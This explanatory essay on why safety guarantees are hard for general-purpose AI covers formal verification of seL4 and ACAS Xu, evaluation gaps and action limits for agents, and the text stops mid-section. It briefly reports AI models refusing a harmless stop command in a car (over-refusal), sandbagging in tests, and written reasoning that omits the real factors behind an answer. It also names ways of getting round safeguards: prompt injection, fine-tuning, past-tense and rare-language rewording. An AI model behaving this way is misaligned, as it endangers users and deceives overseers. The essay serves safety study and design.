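# Safety Guarantees for General-Purpose AI Across Many Tasks

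## What is a safety guarantee, and how do engineers earn one for a single-purpose system?

Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe, in a way outsiders can check. It grew up in aviation, rail, nuclear power and other industries where a failure can kill people. For most of its history it has dealt with systems that have one defined job, such as a railway signal, an autopilot or a reactor shutdown circuit. A general-purpose AI system can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. The usual example is a large language model, which might both draft contracts and edit a company's database. Engineers know fairly well how to earn a safety guarantee for an autopilot, but nobody has yet shown how to earn a comparable one for a large language model. Much of the difficulty comes from assumptions built into the older method.

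*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines safety as preventing a system from harming people, property or the natural environment. A hazard is a condition that can lead to such harm. For example, when a car drifts over a lane line and crashes, the drift is the hazard and the crash is the harm. Risk combines the severity of a hazard with its likelihood. A specification states required or forbidden behaviour precisely enough that someone can check a system against it.

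Khlaaf insists that safety is different from meeting a specification. A system can do exactly what its makers specified and still hurt someone, because the specification was wrong or incomplete. She thinks AI researchers blur this distinction when they treat a system as safe once it does what its designers intend. Safety engineers start with the harm, then work out what the system must not do.

### The four parts of a guarantee

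A guarantee is a claim with four parts, and leaving any of them out makes it hard to know what the claim is worth.

- The property is what the system must never do, or must always maintain. "The system is safe" is no use as a property, since nobody can check it. "The system never reports a clear path while another aircraft is dead ahead" will do, once someone has put numbers on "dead ahead".
- The range of situations is the set of inputs or conditions over which the property holds.
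- The assumptions are whatever the claim needs to be true but does not itself establish: that the sensors work, say, or that the processor adds correctly.
- The strength is how firmly the evidence supports the property over that range.

Safety guarantees come in roughly three strengths. For the weakest, testers try some cases and see no failures. For a statistical bound, which is stronger, testers draw cases at random from a known population and infer an upper limit on the failure rate that holds only for that population. The strongest is proof, which covers every case in the guarantee's range, including those nobody thought to test. When a machine checks the proof, engineers call this formal verification.

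ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, illustrates the gap between testing and proof. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that even this many simulations cannot rule out a faulty output from a neural network, because its inputs vary continuously and those between the tested points can still produce errors.

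A proof that covers a tiny range of situations can be less useful to a passenger than a good test campaign that covers realistic ones, so the strength of a claim is meaningful only when considered with the range of situations it covers.

### From a job to a safety requirement

To build a self-driving car, engineers first define what the system is for and which functions it needs. One function is choosing a lane, and Khlaaf gives a typical system requirement for it: the car shall put itself in the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. This requirement is about doing the job well and doesn't mention anyone else on the road.

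Next, engineers write the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the designers intend the system to work properly. The idea comes from the car industry, where typical entries are weather, geography and time of day. According to Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency now applies a similar definition to any AI-based system. Every later safety claim covers only the conditions in the description. Evidence that a car is safe on a motorway in clear weather does not show that it is safe on city streets or in snow.

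A good description of the range of situations is hard to write. Christensen and colleagues divide it into a list of parameters with their permitted ranges and an account of how the parameters constrain each other. The ranges can be fairly obvious, but the interactions often aren't. For example, a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. When weather is involved, experts may find the relations almost impossible to write down in advance. Experts usually write the description by hand, early in a project, and the result is often incomplete. Christensen and colleagues propose deriving it from recorded operating data instead. Defining the range of situations is therefore a weak point in the method even for single-purpose systems.

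Once the job and the conditions are settled, assessors list the hazards. Two standard techniques are fault tree analysis, which starts from a bad outcome and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it, and failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from each component and works forward. Khlaaf includes a sample entry from autonomous driving in which a software calculation yields "not a number", the value spreads into the speed limit that the planning module uses, and the car accelerates out of control. In the lane example, the hazard is that the car moves over a boundary into space that another driver is about to occupy, even though no part has broken and the car is carrying out its lane requirement correctly.

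The team then rates each hazard by severity and likelihood. The scheme that Khlaaf adapts from a United States military standard, MIL-STD-882E, has four grades of severity, from catastrophic (death or permanent total disability) to minor, and five grades of likelihood, from frequent to improbable. Each hazard gets a code, such as 1C for a catastrophic outcome that happens occasionally, and the team uses these codes to decide which hazards to deal with first. An assessor would presumably give a forced lane change at speed the top grade of severity and argue mostly about its likelihood.

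For each hazard that needs reducing, the team writes down a mitigation, which becomes a safety requirement. In the lane example, the requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make any other road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The team then rates the hazard again with the mitigation in place, and repeats the process until no unacceptable risk is left.

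The first requirement is about reaching the turn. The second limits what the car may impose on other people while it gets there. The two can conflict, because in dense traffic a car that meets the second may miss its turn. The second requirement also includes a number, so a tester can measure whether the car complied. But it assumes that other vehicles are traveling at legal speeds, so it doesn't cover a motorcyclist doing twice the limit. Excluding that case may be a sensible choice, but someone who reads only that "the car changes lanes safely" wouldn't know about it.

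Engineers next design the system to meet the requirements. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists redundancy, physical containment and procedural barriers as the usual means. Engineers give a separate safety function, such as an emergency brake, a target called a safety integrity level, which limits how often it may fail when needed. They then verify the design against its requirements by analysis, testing and sometimes proof.

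Monitoring continues once the system is in service. One useful kind of monitor detects when conditions have left the operational design domain, so that the car can hand over control or stop. Without it, a car whose guarantee doesn't cover snow could keep driving in snow with no warning that the guarantee no longer applies.

The team collects all this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a given context. They break the top claim ("this control system is acceptably safe") into claims about components, processes and operating conditions, each with its own evidence. Lee and colleagues observe that such cases depend on predictability, meaning that the same inputs give the same outputs and engineers understand how the components behave. Once the system has met its fixed requirements, the argument stays mostly the same until the next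 design change or round of certification.

### Why counting failures works for hardware and not for software

In a risk rating, likelihood is harder to estimate for software than for hardware. Hardware parts fail at random, such as when radiation upsets an electronic component or a relay wears out. With enough identical parts in service, engineers can measure the mean time between failures. They can then use those failure rates to calculate the risk soundly.

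Software does not wear out. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same moment. The fault is in every copy from the first day until someone changes the code. The automotive standard ISO 26262 calls such failures systematic because they have a definite cause that only a change in the design, the documentation or a similar factor can remove. Redundancy, such as a second identical relay in case the first fails, helps much less with software because a second copy of the same program generally makes the same mistake when given the same input.

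Engineers can therefore learn little about a program from a failure rate measured on parts. Standards such as IEC 61508 for industrial systems, DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for cars instead prescribe development techniques that get more rigorous as the stakes rise, because careful design, review and analysis should remove more faults. This inference is reasonable but indirect, since the evidence concerns how people built the program more than what it will do. Formal verification analyzes the program itself.

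### A proof about hand-written code: seL4

The best-known success is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) describes how Gerwin Klein and colleagues wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do and proved, with a machine checking each step, that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C meet it. If the proof's assumptions hold, it rules out whole classes of bugs in the C code, including buffer overruns and null pointer dereferences, whatever programs run on the kernel.

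The 2009 proof depended on the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of hand-written assembly code being correct. Later work removed the dependence on the compiler for some processors. As with every proof of this type, people still had to judge whether the specification matched what users needed.

DARPA, the research agency of the United States Department of Defense, tested the kernel in practice in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. *The HACMS Program* (2017), by Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards, describes the work. Engineers rebuilt software on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, using seL4 on the helicopter to keep the critical software apart from the rest. A team of professional attackers started with control of a non-critical compartment on the helicopter and tried but failed to reach the systems that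 fly it.

That result is the weakest grade of evidence because it records only one team's failure over a limited time, but it agrees with the proof and gives some evidence about the assumptions, which the proof could not. Neither result shows that the helicopter flies well. The kernel keeps a compromised camera program away from the flight controls, but it would also run a flight controller that steers into a hill.

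### A proof about a trained network: ACAS Xu

A neural network learns its behaviour rather than having it written line by line. Khlaaf writes that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Reviewing the design is therefore of limited help, and engineers who want a proof have to analyse the trained network.

ACAS Xu was a good first candidate. It advises an unmanned aircraft on whether to turn to avoid an intruder, and its original form was a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which worried people who had to fit it into certified aircraft computers. Developers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together took less than 3 megabytes. Each network serves one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). It takes five numbers as input:

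- the distance to the intruder
- the angle to the intruder
- the intruder's relative heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

It outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the option with the lowest score is chosen.

Each network has six hidden layers with 300 units in total. A layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and replaces every negative result with zero. In symbols, V_i = max(0, W_i·V_{i−1} + B_i). Units that do this are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs, and they make the network hard to verify. If we knew in advance which units were active (passing their value on) and which were inactive (giving zero), the network would be a set of linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could handle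 quickly. But 300 units with two states each make 2^300 combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues also prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance efficiently.

The Reluplex algorithm searches for a counterexample. It takes the network's equations, the limits on the inputs, and the opposite of the desired property, and looks for values that satisfy all of them at once. Any such values give an input on which the network violates the property. If Reluplex establishes that none exist, the property holds everywhere in the input range. During the search, Reluplex temporarily allows the ReLU rule to be broken. It treats the value going into a unit and the value coming out as two separate variables, runs simplex, and then repairs the pairs that disagree. It splits the problem into an "active" case and an "inactive" case only when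 the same pair has needed repair five times. It also keeps tightening the limits on each variable, which often settles a unit's state without a split. The researchers often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the others.

The third of their ten properties shows what a finished specification looks like. If the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" must not get the best score. The specification defines this situation as one where the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and on a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), while the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks to which it applied, in a total of 28,156 seconds (a little under eight hours).

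| Property | Networks | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41; ran out of time on 4 | about 110 hours for the 41 |
| 3: intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| 6: intruder sufficiently far away: always "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
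| 7: large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | ran out of time | – |
| 8: large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": stay with it or give "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

The best general-purpose solver of the time solved only three of eight much simpler problems, with four hours allowed for each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

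The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and slow, and it failed on 35 of the 36 networks. On reflection, the researchers decided that the property was too strict and the networks were fine, because their strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory was acceptable. A proof tool cannot determine whether the network or the specification is at fault, so a person has to examine the counterexample and decide.

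Under property 3, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second would cross in under a second (Katz and colleagues do not point this out, but it follows from simple division). A turn of three degrees per second would do little good by then. The proof is valid, but it shows only that the network behaves sensibly in a small part of its input space. Property 7 covered nearly all of that space, with any angle, any heading and distances up to 60,760 feet, and it was the one on which the tool ran out of time.

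Katz and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their program used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. They measured the accumulated error and corrected for it, but did not claim strict soundness, a guarantee that the tool never reports a false property as true. They also left to future work whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids collisions, which would require a model of how both aircraft move over time. Their proofs concern the scores for one set of inputs at one instant, and assume that the sensors measure those inputs correctly.

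### Neural-network verification in 2025 and 2026

Those solving times are almost ten years old, and tools are now much faster. Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in a competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 25 sets of problems, and the field grew again the following year. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the ACAS Xu networks were tested on 186 problems built from the same ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds on each. Three tools solved all 186, including property 7, which Reluplex could not solve in 2017. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. The best tools now run on graphics processors and calculate upper and lower limits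 for whole layers at once, splitting the problem into cases only where the limits are too loose.

The networks in the competition have grown too, though very unevenly:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Range to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | every state within set bounds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | boxes such as the one in property 3 |
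| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | each colour value shifted by at most 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | small changes around single images |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | from one pixel to all pixels of an image |

The list may include problems that no one has solved, because a tool that runs out of time just scores no points. The last column matters more than the second. The networks are tiny when the proof has to cover every state, and for large networks the property to be proved is nearly always local robustness, meaning that the network assigns the same label to a given input x and to every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most some small δ. One set of problems from indoor robotics tests whether an object classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves by a distance on the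 order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

Proving robustness over a wider range of inputs can take much longer. In 2017, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove an ACAS Xu network robust around one test point for δ = 0.01, and four hours for δ = 0.1. Training can make networks easier to verify, but it has drawbacks. Ladner and colleagues include image classifiers trained this way. One labels 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly, and a leading tool could certify correct and robust answers on 66 per cent. For a wider version of the same network, 14 per cent of the checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each. The transformers, which are similar in design to today's language models, have two or three layers, and their builders deliberately shrank them so that the tools might be able to verify them. They label about 60 per cent of clean images correctly.

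The tools themselves are also hard to trust, because a verifier is a program that can have bugs, and for most hard problems nobody knows the right answer in advance. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict and awards 10 for a right one. The overall winner still had one result in the main track that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, which is a little surprising because its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning written largely by prompting an AI model. Rounding also remains a problem. The organisers tightened their rules on numerical tolerance in 2026, but acknowledge that the verdict on a case very close to the boundary can still change depending on how a computer runs the network. In the longer term, they want to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check,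 which would bring the field nearer to the standard that seL4 set.

Language is a small part of the competition. One problem set, safeNLP, covers two safety questions for chatbots, which are how to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and how to handle medical queries. Its builders sorted the sentences for each question into a positive and a negative class. They generated rewordings of the positive sentences that keep the meaning, and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around the versions of each positive sentence. The task is to prove that a classifier assigns every point in the box to the positive class. The classifier has about 4,000 parameters, fewer than a third as many as an ACAS Xu network. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers, or new rewordings that fall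 outside the box.

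## Why is a system with no fixed task harder to assure?

The proofs about ACAS Xu began with five numbers that describe a dangerous encounter. Engineers could write that description because the networks have one job, and it is fairly clear what failure at that job looks like. Nobody has a comparable description for a large language model, which may do a different job for each customer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described this difficulty in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, well before today's language models existed. They discussed artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that is competent across domains, as a person is. They thought making such a system safe was a different class of problem from making a chess program or a toaster safe.

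### Toasters, chess computers and an aeroplane of unknown design

Engineers who build a nuclear reactor imagine the events that could happen inside it, such as a failed valve or an overheating core, and design it so that none of them becomes a catastrophe. Similarly, a toaster's designer imagines bread and what a heating element does to it. But the toaster's purpose exists only in the designer's mind, so if someone puts a cloth in the slot, the toaster heats the cloth and may start a fire. Every part works as designed, but in a situation the designer did not imagine.

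Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, already falls outside this pattern. Its programmers could not store a good move for every position because there are far too many. A machine that only repeated their choices would also have played no better than they did, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov. They therefore gave up predicting its individual moves, but they had good reason to predict that its moves would tend to lead to positions that count as won under the rules of chess. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this a non-local criterion because it concerns the distant consequences of a move. An onlooker can check a local rule, such as "a bishop moves only diagonally", from the move itself.

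People do millions of different things to feed themselves. These actions share a result, but no short description of the actions themselves covers them all. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that safe behaviour across thousands of contexts may likewise have no simple specification in terms of the behaviours themselves. Deleting a file, for example, is routine in one setting and disastrous in another. Engineers would then have to specify good behaviour by its effects, roughly as "do X only if the consequences of X do not harm people". Only a system that works out the consequences of its actions can be designed to meet that specification.

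Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this puts the engineer in an awkward position, like someone who promises that an aeroplane design is very safe but has no idea whether the plane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. They see no other kind of guarantee for a general system working on unforeseen problems. Inspecting the design might show that the system searches for solutions people would call ethical, but not which solution it will find. Because engineers cannot verify the system's behaviour in every operating context, Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that they must verify what it is trying to do. The verification procedure must also be sound, meaning that it never passes an unsafe system, a property Katz and colleagues stopped short of claiming for Reluplex.

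One weakness of the comparison with chess is that the rules of chess define a win exactly, so Deep Blue's programmers could play it against strong opponents and count the results. Anyone who wants to check a system against "do not harm people" has to decide what counts as harm, to whom, and over how long a period, which brings back the specification problem in a harder form. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also claim only that good behaviour as a whole *may* have no local specification, which leaves room for local rules about particular acts. For example, a bank can forbid a system to make any payment above a set sum without a person's approval, whatever the task.

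In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox report a general consensus that no set of rules can capture every possible situation. They expect advanced systems to meet environments their developers did not program, train or test them for. They would still prefer mathematically provable safety, but that would require a precise statement of human values, which they describe as complex and inconsistent.

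### Where the difficulty comes from

In today's systems, the problem of unforeseen contexts has several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat it as a single problem.

The most obvious reason is the range of inputs and outputs. A chatbot accepts any text and can reply with any text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gives language as an example. People speak thousands of languages, so assuring a model across all of them is a very large job, even before a developer considers what users might ask. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that is uncommon in its training data. Models that also take images and audio have still more inputs to cover.

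Many tasks also have no agreed correct answer. The developers of the ACAS Xu networks could compare each output with the old lookup table, but a police force that asks a language model to summarise a witness statement has no such reference. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that the same fact has countless valid wordings, and that a summary can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true. Mechanical checks don't fully solve this. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 experiment by Rein in which AI-written code that passed its automatic tests was still often unfit for use. According to Lee and colleagues, assessors often fall back on the claim that a system is no worse than the people or software that did the job before. That is a weak basis for a guarantee, because nobody formally certified the earlier arrangement either.

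Whether an output is dangerous often depends on who receives it and where. An invented fact may do no harm in a short story but serious harm in a hospital. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested voice-controlled driving with Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns a driver's speech into text, passes the text to a language model, and converts the reply into a command that moves the car. They tried four general-purpose models on 30 spoken commands, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking. One model refused an instruction to stop, which the researchers connect to over-refusal, the tendency of some models to decline harmless requests. An unnecessary refusal wastes a little time in a chat window but is dangerous in a moving car. Delays are also more serious there. Some models answered in under a tenth of a second, but others took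 many seconds, which is too slow for driving even if it would be acceptable for drafting a letter. The experiment was designed to show that these failures exist, so it doesn't show how often they would happen on the road.

Customers can also change the system after its developer has tested it. They may retrain it on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning, or connect it to tools that let it send messages and run programs. In work covered by the 2025 report, researchers undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on only ten examples of harmful text. Others found that chat models that refuse harmful requests can still behave harmfully when set up as agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. The developer's test results therefore may not hold for a system that a customer has changed.

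Another cause is that developers do not design a large model's abilities. A training algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, millions of times, until the output matches the training data, and the developers find out afterwards what the model can do. Bengio compares the present understanding of these models to that of growing brains or biological cells, rather than that of aeroplanes or power plants. Classical hazard analysis works through a list of a system's functions, but for these models developers can only compile this list after training, and it is incomplete. Lee and colleagues give the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. They say that such behaviours appear only in tests that resemble real use.

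Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose inspecting what a system is trying to do instead of checking its behavior in every context. But Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and that techniques for explaining a model's internal workings need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. This kind of inspection therefore cannot yet support a guarantee.

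Finally, the model may change without its user's knowledge. Many organisations build their products on a model that another company owns and updates. A government department might test a tender-scoring assistant in March and be using a different model under the same name by June. Classical certification relies on engineers being able to freeze the approved configuration, and Lee and colleagues observe that these customers cannot. Since a small number of models now support products in healthcare, finance and education, one faulty update could affect all three sectors at about the same time.

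### The evaluation gap

The two *International AI Safety Reports* are about the closest thing to an official statement of the problem. Governments launched the series after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, although the writers had full control of the content. The 2025 report stated that computer scientists could not give guarantees of the form "System X will not do Y". The 2026 edition likewise finds that nobody can yet offer robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, whereas systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold.

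Both editions describe an "evaluation gap" but define it differently. The 2025 edition defines it as the gap between existing tests and the tests that regulations and company commitments required, while the 2026 edition defines it as the gap between how a model performs in tests before release and how it performs in the world. The second gap is more worrying, because a developer could meet every testing commitment and still have it.

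Bengio and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to the tests. Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut that would be useless elsewhere. In experiments, models have also done worse in tests than in other settings, a pattern called sandbagging, and models now more often distinguish a test from real use. That undermines inference from samples, which assumes that behaviour in the test resembles behaviour afterwards.

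Even a well-made benchmark may miss important failures. In one study, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. A separate medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark results. The medical result is more persuasive about everyday use because it comes from real interactions, whereas the researchers in the other study had altered the models on purpose.

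The rest of the gap exists because the system has more possible uses than any test designer can list in advance. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, users found ways around its safety training within days. Better benchmarks would help with the other problems but would not reduce the number of possible uses.

### Narrow and general systems in policing

Relins and Birks, of the University of Leeds, make the most detailed comparison between narrow and general systems. Police forces have used narrow AI for years to match faces, map likely crime and estimate whether someone will reoffend. Some now want general-purpose models to summarise intelligence and draft reports. Relins and Birks compare the two on the four properties that official guidance on AI in policing usually emphasises.

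| Property | Narrow system, such as a reoffending score | General-purpose model, such as a written case summary |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Developers define the right answer in advance and count errors | Open-ended text has no settled standard of correctness |
| Bias | Analysts compare error rates between groups | Slanted wording can escape a statistical comparison |
| Explainability | Analysts vary the inputs and see which ones move the score | The model writes a fluent explanation that may not match how it reached the output |
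| Accountability | The score stops where the officer's judgement begins | The model does the analysis that the officer would have done |

A model that writes summaries for a police force might describe one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed". An analyst couldn't count either word as an error on its own, and a force that generates thousands of summaries may not have time to read them closely enough to notice the bias. The model's explanations can also mislead. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's written reasoning frequently leaves out the factors that determined its answer. An officer who reads a convincing justification may therefore be worse placed than one who sees only a score, because a score doesn't appear to explain the answer.

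Because of their claim about accountability, they reject the usual remedy of having a person check each output. To find a mistake in a summary of a long case file, the reviewer must already know what the file contains or read it again, so the tool saves no work. This seems too strong as a general rule. Checking can be much quicker than writing, for instance when a summary cites the page for each statement. The argument holds better for omissions, because those citations don't show a reviewer what the summary left out.

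Relins and Birks also describe a change in how safety work happens. To build a narrow tool, a team has to define the task, collect labelled examples and measure errors, so it does much of the safety work even if it doesn't intend to. With a general-purpose model, creating a new application takes about as much work as writing a prompt, and the safety work becomes optional. They concede that the older process did not make narrow tools safe, and that narrow AI in criminal justice has a record of failures, but they claim that the process made those failures possible to find.

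Relins and Birks's preprint has not yet passed peer review, and they argue from existing literature without directly comparing two systems. They may also blame the model for some problems that come from the task. If a police force asks a language model only whether a report mentions a weapon, the question has a right answer, and staff can estimate the error rate from a labelled sample. Relins and Birks would still class this as general-purpose AI, because they think the classification should depend on the model, however it is packaged.

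### A difference of kind or of degree?

Relins and Birks, like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, say that systems with no fixed task differ qualitatively from narrow ones. Experience with narrow machines gives some reason to doubt this. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists automated vehicles in the United States that got stuck in wet concrete or failed to clear the way for emergency vehicles. These cars have one task, but there is no end to the rare situations they can meet on the road. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), also on automated vehicles, explains that engineers inevitably lack some knowledge of an open setting, so their requirements are incomplete, and so are the tests they derive from them.

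Mobile robots have the same trouble at lower speeds. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe robots that work in open yards where people also ride bicycles. If the engineers overlooked a type of moving object, the robot may evade it wrongly even though it does exactly what they specified. Adler and Klaes also report that learned models for common classification tasks got between one in ten and one in a thousand cases wrong, while the strictest safety integrity level allows a safety function to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Even the best of those classifiers failed ten times as often as that level allows, even though each had only one task.

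Several of the causes above also apply to narrow systems. The ACAS Xu networks learned their behaviour too, and a supplier can update a narrow model without notice as easily as a general one. Lee and colleagues think AI breaks the classical approach, but they accept that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilistic risk and with systems whose operation drifts over time.

The car and the robot still have a reasonably stable list of harms to avoid. A manufacturer who has never thought about wet concrete still knows that the car must not hit people. If the surroundings prove too varied, the operator can fence off the yard or lower the speed limit, though performance will suffer somewhat. With a general-purpose model, the harms themselves change with the task, from a missed diagnosis to a deleted database, and an operator who restricts the model to a fixed set of tasks gives up its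 generality. General-purpose systems also face the most open environments, but that seems to be a difference of degree. Lacking a fixed task is closer to a difference of kind, because engineers start from the task when they derive hazards and then requirements. Whether or not that distinction holds, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) concludes that building something simpler may be wiser in many safety-critical settings, because more general systems enter more complex domains with hazards of their own.

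Generality may also make a system easier to assure. Engineers of automated vehicles tend to add a separate fix for each difficult case, and *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* notes that as these fixes accumulate, the vehicle becomes more complex and less flexible. A system with broad knowledge might recognise that it should avoid wet concrete without having a rule about concrete. It might also apply an instruction such as "do not reveal a patient's condition" to a letter, a spreadsheet or a conversation in Welsh, whereas a narrow filter would need a separate definition for each. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's point about the toaster supports this, because a system can follow a rule about consequences only if it can foresee them.

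The evidence for this advantage is still thin. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) observes that the safety requirements for machines such as cars and robots are scattered across regulations, incident reports and unstated human expectations. It proposes using large general-purpose models to help turn this material into formal specifications, subject to consistency checks, empirical evidence and human review. This is a research agenda for writing rules down, which is easier than obeying them. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers bypassed models' safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. The models presumably understood the past tense and failed for some other reason.

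## Which safety properties could hold in every task?

Nobody can list the hazards of a system whose tasks are unknown, but engineers can look for rules that make sense whatever the task. The limit on payments without a person's approval is one candidate. "Never cause harm" is another, and it covers far more, but it is hard to see how anyone would check it. Three questions help to sort the candidates:

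- Can someone state the property without naming the task?
- Can a person or a program recognise a violation?
- Does the property still prevent harm when the task changes?

For example, an office assistant built on a language model might be able to read and send its owner's email, edit her files, and make payments from her firm's account. One morning she might ask it to pay a supplier's invoice for £1,800, summarise a letter from her hospital consultant, and draft a report on security weaknesses in the firm's network.

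### Limits on actions

Suppose the assistant may not pay out more than £2,000 without the owner's approval. This rule depends only on the amount and the approval, whatever the payment is for. A program can detect a violation by comparing the payment with the limit and checking for approval. The rule also applies while the assistant reads the hospital letter, which helps against prompt injection.

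Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, call such properties boundary-enforceable. An agent framework is the ordinary software that turns a model's outputs into actions. It offers the model a fixed list of action types, each with arguments such as an amount or a file path. A property is boundary-enforceable if someone can write it in terms of those actions, their arguments, the resulting events and the system's state, without interpreting any text. Their examples include rules about network access, irreversible payments and destroying files.

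Some rules concern the order of actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a plan as a sequence of actions, π = (a₁, …, aₙ). A safety property φ is a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about "before", "always" and "never". The plan is safe if the sequence satisfies the formula, written π ⊨ φ. "Authentication comes before any access to data" and the payment limit are both rules of this type.

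Action limits are less effective at preventing harm. If the £1,800 goes to a fraudster, the assistant has still obeyed the rule. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a system for policing agents, notes that sending money is proper when the user has asked for refunds but theft when she has asked for a summary of her inbox. A fixed rule can't block the theft without also blocking the refunds. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) makes the same point about software functions in general.

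Asking for approval resolves this dilemma only for payments above the threshold. Below it, the assistant could make ten bad payments of £1,800 in a day. A cap on the daily total would close that gap and could still be defined without reference to any task. Action limits seem much better at bounding losses than at distinguishing proper payments from improper ones.

*Contextual Agent Security* (2025) proposes replacing the fixed rule with a policy that a language model writes for each request and ordinary software enforces. When the owner asks for a summary, the policy would presumably forbid all payments. This is a tighter rule, but it depends on the task and on a model having understood the task correctly. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.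 They also rate the certainty of seven of their nine main findings as very low, so these figures suggest a risk but don't reliably estimate its size.

### Limits on where information flows

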